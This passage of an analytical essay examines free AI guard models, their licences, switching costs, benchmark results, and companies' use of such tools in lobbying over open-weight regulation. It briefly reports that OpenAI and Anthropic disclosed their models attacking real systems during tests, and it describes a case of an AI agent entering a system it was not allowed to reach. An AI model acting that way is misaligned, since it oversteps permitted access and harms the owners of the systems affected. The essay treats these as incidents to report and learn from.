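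Meta comes closest to suggesting a tie. Its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as "designed to work with the Llama 4 line of models". Yet the template on the same page, which has spaces for the user's message and the chatbot's answer, does not require the answer to come from Llama. The only technical link is that images must have the same format as those submitted to Llama 4.

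### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Llama Guard 4 has fourteen built-in categories and ShieldGemma has four. Users of Llama Guard can edit the category descriptions in the prompt, and ShieldGemma takes the text of a policy as input each time it runs, so OpenAI exaggerates the difference from its own model when it calls both "prebaked". But both models were trained on their developers' definitions, and Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how a user words a policy.

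OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy the user supplies, and competitors now offer something similar. IBM lets users of Granite Guardian supply their own criteria, and NVIDIA added support for custom policies to Nemotron 3.5. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes three guard models that apply user-written policies to the actions of AI agents. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with about 21 billion for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Users who have written their own policy can therefore take it to another supplier.

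| | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Google | OpenAI | Nvidia |
| Licence | Llama 4 Community License | Gemma Terms of Use | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | OpenMDW and the Gemma terms |
| Main conditions | "Built with Llama", naming rule, 700-million-user limit, apparent EU exclusion | Pass on Google's use restrictions | Keep legal notices | Google's use restrictions |
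| Base model | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 2 (text) or Gemma 3 (images) | gpt-oss | Google's Gemma 3 |
| Definition of harm | 14 categories with editable descriptions | Four categories, with the policy text in the prompt | The user's policy | Nvidia's categories or the user's policy |
| Form of answer | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | Probability of a violation (text version) | Whatever the policy asks for | "Safe" or "unsafe", with optional categories |
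| Can check competitors' chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes, text only | Yes |

### What it takes to switch

Suppose the shop wants to replace Llama Guard 4 with the text version of ShieldGemma. It has to download the new model, rewrite the prompt because Google's template differs from Meta's, and change the code that reads the answer. Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" followed by a code such as S11, while ShieldGemma gives a probability between 0 and 1, so the shop must choose a cutoff. Google's examples check for one type of harm at a time, so a full check may take four runs.

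Free software can do some of this work. Mozilla.ai, for example, publishes adapters that let a program call different guard models in much the same way. Its page on *GraniteGuardian* describes the adapter for IBM's model.

No adapter can make the categories match. Llama Guard's S11 covers suicide and self-harm, so the shop may have set its website to show a helpline whenever that code appears. ShieldGemma puts instructions for suicide under "dangerous content", together with firearms and terrorism. The shop would have to write a narrower policy for self-harm and test whether ShieldGemma follows it. Llama Guard's categories for privacy, defamation, elections and specialised advice have no counterpart in ShieldGemma.

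Most of the cost of switching is probably in testing. The shop needs to know which harmful messages the new model misses and how many harmless customers it blocks. Published scores don't help much, and Meta leaves competitors out of its results for Llama Guard 4 because their models follow different policies. The shop would need a few hundred of its own messages with the correct labels, and somebody to check them. It could then reuse them to test every later candidate.

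Users who write their own policy don't have to match categories, but they still have to do the testing. OpenAI recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. If the shop adjusts its policy to suit one model, the policy may work less well on another.

These costs would arise with any supplier, including a nonprofit, so they are poor evidence of deliberate lock-in, but they do encourage users to stay. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a "drop-in replacement" for most of the previous generation, so upgrading within Meta's range is easier than leaving it. But this ties the shop only to Meta's guard model, not to its language models. The shop can replace its chatbot and keep Llama Guard, so the tool is a weak way to keep customers and probably benefits Meta less than the "Built with Llama" label does.

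### Was OpenAI's release aimed at Anthropic?

A company can also use a free tool against a competitor without tying users to its own models. Nolan's November 2025 Fortune article raised the suspicion that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to weaken Anthropic's lead among business customers. Claude's reputation for safety rests partly on Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output against written rules, and OpenAI was now giving away something similar.

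The evidence for this is circumstantial. Besides the overall market shares, Nolan cites the Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic had 42% of the business market for coding and OpenAI had 21%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and even if its figures are right, they show only that OpenAI had a reason to act. Nolan attributes the suspicion to unnamed people and quotes no internal document or OpenAI employee. OpenAI referred her to its announcement and technical report.

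Some details of the release fit the theory badly. OpenAI's examples were a gaming forum and a product review site, and its early testers included the chat platform Discord. These organisations need to moderate what people post, and Claude was winning in a different market. Anthropic's customers can also use gpt-oss-safeguard with Claude. But Nolan reports that OpenAI also presented the tool as a way for businesses to control how AI handles medical and personnel records. The competitive motive is plausible, but Nolan's article doesn't establish it.

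### Does OpenAI's idea of safety come with the model?

John Thickstun objects to industry-wide use of OpenAI's standards because, he argues, any safety standard reflects "the values and priorities of the organization that creates it", along with the defects of its models. He also fears that the industry would stop investigating what different parts of society need from AI safety.

This is a fair description of guard models with fixed categories. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a paper on software for writing AI policies, similarly criticises ready-made guardrails because their providers choose the principles, often state them vaguely, and give the organisations using the guardrails no control over them.

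ROOST answers that gpt-oss-safeguard works on a "bring your own policy" basis, so organisations "don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards". For example, a forum for cancer patients can allow frank descriptions of the body that a children's game would ban. This answer holds for the written rules, but the model still interprets them as OpenAI trained it to.

OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach gpt-oss-safeguard copies, by giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. It says it also trained gpt-oss-safeguard to label content under a given policy, but doesn't say whether it used the same tasks. If the shop's policy forbids "insulting" replies and gives no examples, the model has to rely on what it learned about insults during training.

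*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow policies they have not seen before. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used AI models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions. For example, a shop might ban discussion of refund limits except with its own staff. The hardest policies replaced familiar ideas with invented concepts defined in the text, so a model could not rely on what it had already learned about safety. A model scored only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

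| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

This test is much harsher than asking whether a message is safe, since one wrong rule out of 16 counts as failure. The policies were also longer than OpenAI recommends. Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% should concern anyone whose rules have exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model one rule at a time, with the exceptions that affected it, the model's score on policies with exceptions rose to 42.3%. The shop could do the same, but it would have to run the model once for every rule.

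The results do not show that the model was applying OpenAI's rules instead. GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model, also did badly on invented concepts, so the task itself may be hard. Testing Thickstun's worry directly would require writing policies that contradict OpenAI's and checking whether the model's mistakes tend to match OpenAI's position.

The model's written reasoning would be only a partial guide in such a test, since OpenAI warns that it can include language that does not reflect the policy the user supplied.

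ROOST's answer also depends on users writing their own policies. A large platform has staff for this, but the shop may well copy a policy from the internet. OpenAI has published ready-made ones, including a set for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). If most small companies copy these, OpenAI's definitions could become the standard, even though its licence and model allow any others.

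## Have the releases been used to argue against regulation?

Free guard models do little to tie customers to a developer's language models. The argument that the tools are promotion therefore depends heavily on its other claim, that developers use them to resist regulation. That could mean that a company releases a tool while officials are considering a rule, that it cites the tool as a reason to reject the rule, or that officials change the rule because of the tool. Comparing dates is enough to check the first. The second requires a document in which the company cites the tool, and the third requires evidence of why officials acted, which is much harder to get.

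### Nvidia's letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The clearest case began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost far less. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites a report that some officials also wanted to limit the use of open models.

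The industry replied with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. The signatories argued that open weights reduce costs, increase competition and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they said defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix a model's faults when they can inspect it. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

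The letter was plainly lobbying, but it did not mention any particular safety tool. The tools came the following Monday, 27 July, when Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Ten of the alliance's 37 founding organisations, including Nvidia, had signed the letter.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announces a new free safety tool and argues for lighter regulation in the same document. Under a separate heading, it asks policymakers and regulators to treat open models, harnesses and security tooling as defensive assets, and warns that blanket restrictions on the most capable open systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. But it also calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and "clear rules against malicious misuse".

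### What the members contributed

Nvidia's new tool was NOOA, a research framework for building harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that lets it take actions, such as opening files or running programs. NOOA is meant to make those actions easier to test, trace and audit.

The other contributions covered many parts of computer security. HPE worked on a system for verifying AI agents' identities, and Hugging Face had offered the PyTorch Foundation a file format that stores model weights without letting hidden code run. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find software bugs and prove that attackers could exploit them. The announcement also listed Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI, which is not primarily a safety tool and needs safeguards of its own.

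By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members and a much longer list of tools, according to NVIDIA. Many of the tools were not new. Amazon had published Cedar, a language for stating what a program may do, in 2023, and Microsoft had published PyRIT, a kit for attacking one's own AI systems, in early 2024. Relisting old tools does not harm their users, but it makes the alliance look more productive than it was. Mistral, a French AI company, did release a new guard model, Shieldstral, that day under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It is probably the most useful of the new contributions for a small business with a chatbot.

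### Do the tools support the argument?

Officials were worried about hostile people misusing powerful open models and about Chinese companies copying American ones. NOOA addresses neither problem. It helps companies that want to control their own agents, but someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to use it.

Nvidia mainly argued instead that defenders need open models. It cited the recent break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weight model to analyse the attack after closed models refused to help. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Nvidia having released any tools.

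Nvidia did not spell out the better argument linking the tools to the policy, which is that many guard models are themselves open-weight. A broad ban on Chinese open-weight models could have covered Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and anything built on it. An American company using Qwen3Guard would then have lost its protection because of a law intended to improve safety. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting guard models, but someone would have to raise the issue with them.

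### A voluntary system for reporting incidents

On 4 August members of the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited the public to comment. The model for SAFE is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses in flying.

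If a company's AI agent got into a system it was not meant to reach, the company would give SAFE the details in confidence, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. SAFE would notify anyone affected, look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way, and publish advice. For this kind of accident, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations such as blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear.

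New York's new AI law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). A company could tell lawmakers that SAFE makes such laws unnecessary, but the Linux Foundation did not argue this and wrote that SAFE would respect existing legal obligations. The comparison with aviation supports having both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and NASA's voluntary system collects the smaller problems that would otherwise go unreported.

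The SAFE proposal came out on the day that Black Hat, a large annual security conference, began in Las Vegas, and a security group would naturally announce its plans there. White House officials also briefed AI companies that day on a new framework for reviewing advanced models, but the shared date is weak evidence that the proposal and the briefing were connected.

### Who controls the alliance?

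The alliance began as Nvidia's project, and some people in the industry doubted that competitors would trust a security group run by one company. On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. The foundation promised neutral governance, which should make it harder for Nvidia to steer the tools towards its own products.

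But the Linux Foundation is neutral only between suppliers. It had signed the open-weights letter, and on the day the alliance launched, the foundation published its own note to policymakers, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The note repeated Nvidia's "defensive assets" argument and warned against sweeping restrictions on open methods. Moving the alliance to the foundation did little to separate the security work from the lobbying.

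Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research company IDC, had a more practical concern about who checks the contributed code. "How do you validate that?" he asked, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). He thought signing code might help, but noted that open-source projects depend largely on volunteers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had attacked real systems during tests. SAFE is supposed to learn from exactly these incidents, but neither company had joined the alliance by September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

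### Do companies' positions follow their revenue?

Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people want to run. Companies that sell access to closed models have more to lose, because a free model may replace the one they charge for.

| Company | Main sources of revenue related to AI | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance |
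|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed on 24 July | Founder |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | Signed on 24 July | Founding member |
| Meta | Advertising, and more recently access to its models | Signed on 24 July | Not on Nvidia's list of partners |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Signed within days | Not a member on 4 August |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Signed within days | Not a member in September |
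| Anthropic | Closed models | Not among the signatories on 3 August | Not a member in September |

The pattern looked clearest on the first day, when Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the three biggest absentees and the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and by 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including theirs. Revenue may explain why they hesitated, but it did not stop them from signing. Both also publish some open-weight models, and signing required nothing further of them. Meta is an imperfect fit too, because it signed on the first day although it had kept the weights of its new Muse Spark model to itself.

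Because Anthropic was absent, critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the opposite accusation, that the company was using safety as an excuse to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that banning Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that a ban would not stop the people most likely to misuse a model, because they are not legitimate American businesses.

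Amodei wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He accepted the letter's claims about access and customer control, and partly accepted its claim about competition. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that they help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He said testing before release should settle such questions.

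Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese competitors, and chip controls would also reduce Nvidia's potential sales. Compulsory testing suits Anthropic less, because it would have to submit its own models, though a large company can absorb the expense more easily than a small one. The Next Web points out that Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, so he did not invent the argument for this dispute. But Anthropic has sold closed models throughout that time, so his consistency does not show whether his belief or the company's commercial interest came first.

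It makes more sense to judge Nvidia's case for openness and Anthropic's case for testing by their evidence than by what each company sells. Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells Claude, so anyone who dismisses one argument for commercial interest should dismiss the other too.

### Did Nvidia's campaign change the rules?

Eleven days after the letter, the White House had excluded open models from its framework for reviewing advanced AI before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The exclusion favored the signatories. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and lets the government examine them for up to 30 days. It also explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

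Nvidia had access to the people involved. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the week before the briefing, and Nvidia staff attended the meetings about the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In November, Deccan Chronicle ran a Reuters article under the headline *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026). If Nvidia influenced the decision, Huang's relationship with Trump probably mattered more than NOOA.

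The exemption has other plausible explanations. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The framework is also voluntary, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to cooperate with it. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), defended the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and that treating them identically would only create paperwork.

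That last argument has a weakness, because a company cannot take back published weights, so a review before release should be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might add open models later. She also quoted critics of the decision to keep the framework secret, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out who influenced the framework.

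The letter's other aim was to prevent a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the distillation allegations. But the administration later considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

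Nvidia's release came at a convenient time, and the company used it to argue against restrictions. No one has shown that the campaign changed any rule, and there is even less evidence that the free tools did.

### Did Meta use Llama Guard in the same way?

Meta released Purple Llama, the project that included Llama Guard, on 7 December 2023. EU negotiators were holding their final talks on the AI Act, which started on 6 December and ended in a deal late on 8 December. One dispute was over how strictly to treat general-purpose models, including the open ones that the final law partly exempted.

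Purple Llama came too late to have much influence on the EU AI Act, though its timing looks suspicious. Meta launched it on 7 December 2023, during the final negotiations over the Act, but France, Germany and Italy had already pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in November. The commitments that Meta cited at the launch were also voluntary ones made to the White House, separate from the EU rules.

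In 2024 Meta opposed new limits on open models in the United States. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, asked for comments that year on the risks and benefits of open weights. In July it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It focused on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already make possible. Llama Guard can reduce accidents at companies that install it, but it barely affects the marginal risk from attackers, who can leave it out.

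California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. In a letter to the bill's author, Meta objected that the bill would discourage open-source releases and rely on standards that didn't exist. Neither objection depends on Llama Guard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He did not cite free safety tools as a reason.

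Mark Zuckerberg brought Llama Guard into the public debate in July 2024, while the California bill was before the legislature. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he divided the harms of AI into unintentional and intentional ones, and mentioned Llama Guard in connection with unintentional harm, where it can help. For intentional harm, he argued instead that governments and large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller attackers in check. He also expected governments to conclude that supporting open source was in their interest.

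The essay is political advocacy, and it uses a free safety tool to make openness look safer. It does not go so far as to argue that legislators should drop a particular requirement because companies can download Llama Guard. Transformer's complaint that Meta's executives mention their safeguards in congressional testimony is more serious, since legislators may not realise that the safeguards are optional. Even so, taking credit for a tool is not as bad as offering it in place of a law.

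In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In his statement, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but he did not mention Llama Guard. The evidence therefore shows that Meta used Llama Guard to promote openness in general, but not that the tool was important to its campaigns against specific rules.

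### OpenAI's policies for teenagers

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI published policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for its guard model gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that runs a homework app, for example, can paste a policy into the guard model and check messages without writing its own rules. The policies also work with other reasoning models.

The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped OpenAI decide what to include and how to handle difficult cases. In OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that developers often start from scratch and that the policies help set a "meaningful safety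 floor".

OpenAI called the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and told developers to adapt them and combine them with other protections, such as user controls and monitoring. It also wrote that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies, so an app that relies on them may be less well protected than ChatGPT.

Political pressure on OpenAI had been growing since August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how OpenAI, Meta and other companies protected children who used chatbots as companions. Several more families sued OpenAI in November.

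California lawmakers had passed two bills on companion chatbots. In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, and technology industry groups had lobbied against it.

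OpenAI welcomed SB 243 once Newsom had signed it. After he vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI. OpenAI filed a competing measure in December. In January 2026 the two organisations agreed to combine their proposals, and OpenAI promised money for the campaign.

OpenAI therefore resisted its critics' original proposal but supported a compromise that it had helped to write. The teen policies were probably not an attempt to show that no law was needed. A law could have made them more popular, since companies required to protect teenagers would look for a cheap way to do it. But the compromise also meant that Torney was praising the work of his organisation's new political partner. Common Sense Media had been a severe critic of AI companions and may well have improved the policies, but his approval is weaker evidence than it would have been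 six months earlier.

The release came at a convenient time for OpenAI, as it would have on almost any date after the Raine lawsuit. The announcement doesn't mention a bill, ballot measure or lawsuit, and it contains no request to lawmakers, but it does refer to the Teen Safety Blueprint, in which OpenAI called for protections across the industry. There is no good evidence that the policies changed a rule or that OpenAI published them for that purpose. They would not have helped OpenAI much in court either, since the families were suing over ChatGPT and the policies are for other companies' products.

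A more substantial criticism is that none of the six areas the policies cover is specifically about suicide or self-harm, the subject of the best-known lawsuits. A developer would need a separate policy, or a guard model with a category for it, such as Llama Guard 4. The policies also deal mainly with the content of messages, while some of the harm may come from how a chatbot behaves over months. Mathilde Cerioli, the chief scientist of everyone.ai, called content policies an important first step. Her organisation has written an additional policy on chatbots that encourage teenagers to rely on them too much or form an exclusive relationship with them.

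### Is it wrong to cite a free tool in a policy debate?

Companies are entitled to tell lawmakers about their tools. Someone drafting a rule needs to know what protection already exists and what it costs, and the people who build the tools often know this best. Nvidia and its allies made their argument in public and under their own names, and Amodei replied to their letter three days later, so lawmakers could read both.

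Free tools can also be an argument for stricter laws. Small companies often ask for exemptions because they cannot afford to comply. A legislator could reasonably answer that a shop has no excuse for leaving its chatbot unfiltered if it can download a guard model for free.

Citing a safety tool as an argument against a rule is misleading when the tool addresses a different harm from the one the rule is meant to prevent. Llama Guard, for example, is relevant to a law about chatbots that give children dangerous advice, but almost irrelevant to one about people who download powerful models to plan attacks. Nvidia blurred this distinction by asking officials to treat both open models and security tools as defensive assets. The restrictions under discussion in Washington concerned models, especially Chinese ones, not programs that look for security flaws. Defending the two together made the controversial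 models look as harmless as the uncontroversial security tools.

Even a relevant tool is a poor substitute for a rule if hardly any companies use it. A law can require every company with a chatbot to screen for suicidal messages, but a developer that publishes a guard model can only hope that the companies with the least protection will hear about it, install it and keep it on.

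## Do smaller deployers use the tools?

The public-good reading holds only if small companies use the tools and had nothing equally good before. It is hard to check whether they use them, because a company that downloads a model doesn't have to tell anyone what it does with it.

### Download counts

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, which shows how many times each model was downloaded in the past month. In late August 2026, OpenAI's page there for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model showed 5,595 downloads.

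That number could reflect very different kinds of use, because Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not the people or companies making them. Twenty companies that each had a server download the model nine times a day would produce about the same total as 5,500 programmers who each tried it once and deleted it. Researchers who download a guard model to test it also add to the count. But a hosting company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers, and a large platform may copy one download onto hundreds of machines.

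The count is an especially poor measure of use by small companies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model needs an expensive chip, so a small company would be more likely to choose the smaller version or pay someone else to run the model.

Figures for Coop have the same problem. Coop is free software from the nonprofit ROOST that helps moderators review posts and messages that users have reported or a classifier has flagged. By 13 September 2026, ROOST (2026) had counted 20,107 copies of Coop's code taken from GitHub, a site for sharing code, by 2,057 "cloners". But Coop's GitHub page had only 942 different visitors. People normally look at a project before they copy it, so many of the cloners were probably automated systems.

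Researchers could also search public code for programs that load a guard model, which would show what each program does with the model's label. But the search would miss shops that keep their website code private, and it would pick up many student projects that never had a customer.

### A survey of people who already care

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, asked its members about their safety practices in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues received 110 responses. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10 on average. Their main reasons were, in order, legal risk, regulation and customer satisfaction.

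Some respondents used IBM's Granite Guardian, and others used tools they had built themselves. They most often asked for better safety tests, because they did not trust the existing ones. Automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) came next, followed by better guardrails. Meta, Google and IBM had all released free guard models by the end of that year, but these evidently hadn't satisfied everyone.

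The survey is weak evidence about smaller deployers. About half of the responses came from enterprises, although enterprises made up only 19% of the alliance's members and start-ups 35%. Members of an open AI alliance are also more likely than a typical shop owner to have heard of Llama Guard. Meta and IBM, which led the alliance's safety work, both publish guard models, though the request for better guardrails does not make those models look good.

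### ROOST and its users

ROOST has better evidence of use because it knows who some of its users are. It began at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to PR Newswire (2025). Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that ROOST had raised $27 million for its first four years, a little under $7 million a year.

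A start-up called Cove originally sold Coop as a hosted service. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors. Cove's customers had never run the software themselves, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it on their own servers. It released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. The February version could connect to free detection tools from Google and OpenAI and to Meta's software for recognising known images.

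ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) lists newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps, nonprofits and large companies among Coop's users, but names only Notion, which had used Cove before the sale. An unnamed organisation told ROOST that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%, but it has tens of millions of users, so it is hardly a smaller deployer.

ROOST also publishes Osprey, software that applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens, and lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. Discord built Osprey for its own use before sharing it. The three platforms' use of Osprey is evidence that serious platforms trust it, but all three employ engineers who can run it.

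ROOST admits it doesn't know who some of Coop's users are, because they run the software on their own servers and have never been in touch. Its list of adopters is therefore incomplete, and small organisations may be the most likely to be missing.

### A small platform's experience

Kyodo, a messaging platform for online communities, is the best-documented small user. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes how Kyodo's team of six reviewers replaced a system they had built themselves. The old system could only group reports by user and had no queues, so a backlog kept growing. The team also had to report each case of suspected child abuse by hand to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects such reports.

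Kyodo switched to Coop after about two weeks of experiments. The team reviewed roughly 5,600 cases in one week with the tool. It sent NCMEC 19 reports in less than two weeks, and ROOST writes that the threats it reported would otherwise have gone undetected. But Kyodo had already been reporting cases by hand, so some of the 19 might have been found anyway.

Kyodo pays $260 a month for servers, which ROOST calls a 60% reduction compared with the alternatives, so the alternatives would have cost about $650. The $390 saving is welcome but probably wasn't decisive. Kyodo's chief executive was more enthusiastic about automatic reporting and the help the team received. The documentation was incomplete when Kyodo started, and ROOST's volunteers helped find errors and reduce the storage Coop needed. One problem the chief executive raised was fixed within two days. A developer that publishes a guard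 model online and moves on to its next release doesn't provide this kind of support.

The case is good evidence that a small team can benefit from free safety software, though ROOST wrote the account and wants more users. It is weaker evidence for open-weight guard models, because Kyodo's system checks content with OpenAI's hosted Moderation API. Kyodo therefore depends on OpenAI to keep that service free and running. ROOST writes that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's own systems, but its diagram shows content going to OpenAI's service.

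### What a guard model costs to run

Safety models that are free to download still cost money to run. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters and needs a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H100. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, keeping the model available all month would cost about $1,460, even if the chip sat idle most of the night.

Smaller models need much less memory. In October 2026 the start-up Musubi contributed PolicyLM, a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters, to ROOST's collection. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take about 3.4 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can hold. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, explain that PolicyLM reads the user's policy and scores several categories at once, without writing out an answer word by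 word. That makes it fast enough for live chat. Models that write out their reasoning can take seconds per check, and OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for cases where speed matters less than a good label with an explanation.

The shop's cheapest option is to pay a host for each message. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller OpenAI model at $0.075 per million tokens of input and $0.30 per million tokens of output. Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 10,000 customer messages a month and the shop checks every message and every reply. With a policy of 500 tokens, 100 tokens of text to check and an answer of 200 tokens, the month's 20,000 checks would cost:

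- 12 million input tokens × $0.075 per million = $0.90
- 4 million output tokens × $0.30 per million = $1.20

The total is $2.10. The shop gives up some of the benefits of open weights this way, since its customers' messages go to another company. OpenRouter lists only one host for this model, but the open weights still allow any other company to offer it if that host closes or raises its price.

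For most small companies, staff time is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Somebody has to write the policy, connect the guard model to the website, test it and deal with customers it blocks by mistake. OpenAI tells users that open-weight models are "self-managed and self-serviced". A shop with no programmer may spend less on a $1,000 subscription with a support line than on setting up and running a free model.

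### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier, built with help from NCMEC, that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and whether it is AI-generated. Platforms can recognise known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. A newly made image has no such fingerprint, so platforms need a classifier to find it.

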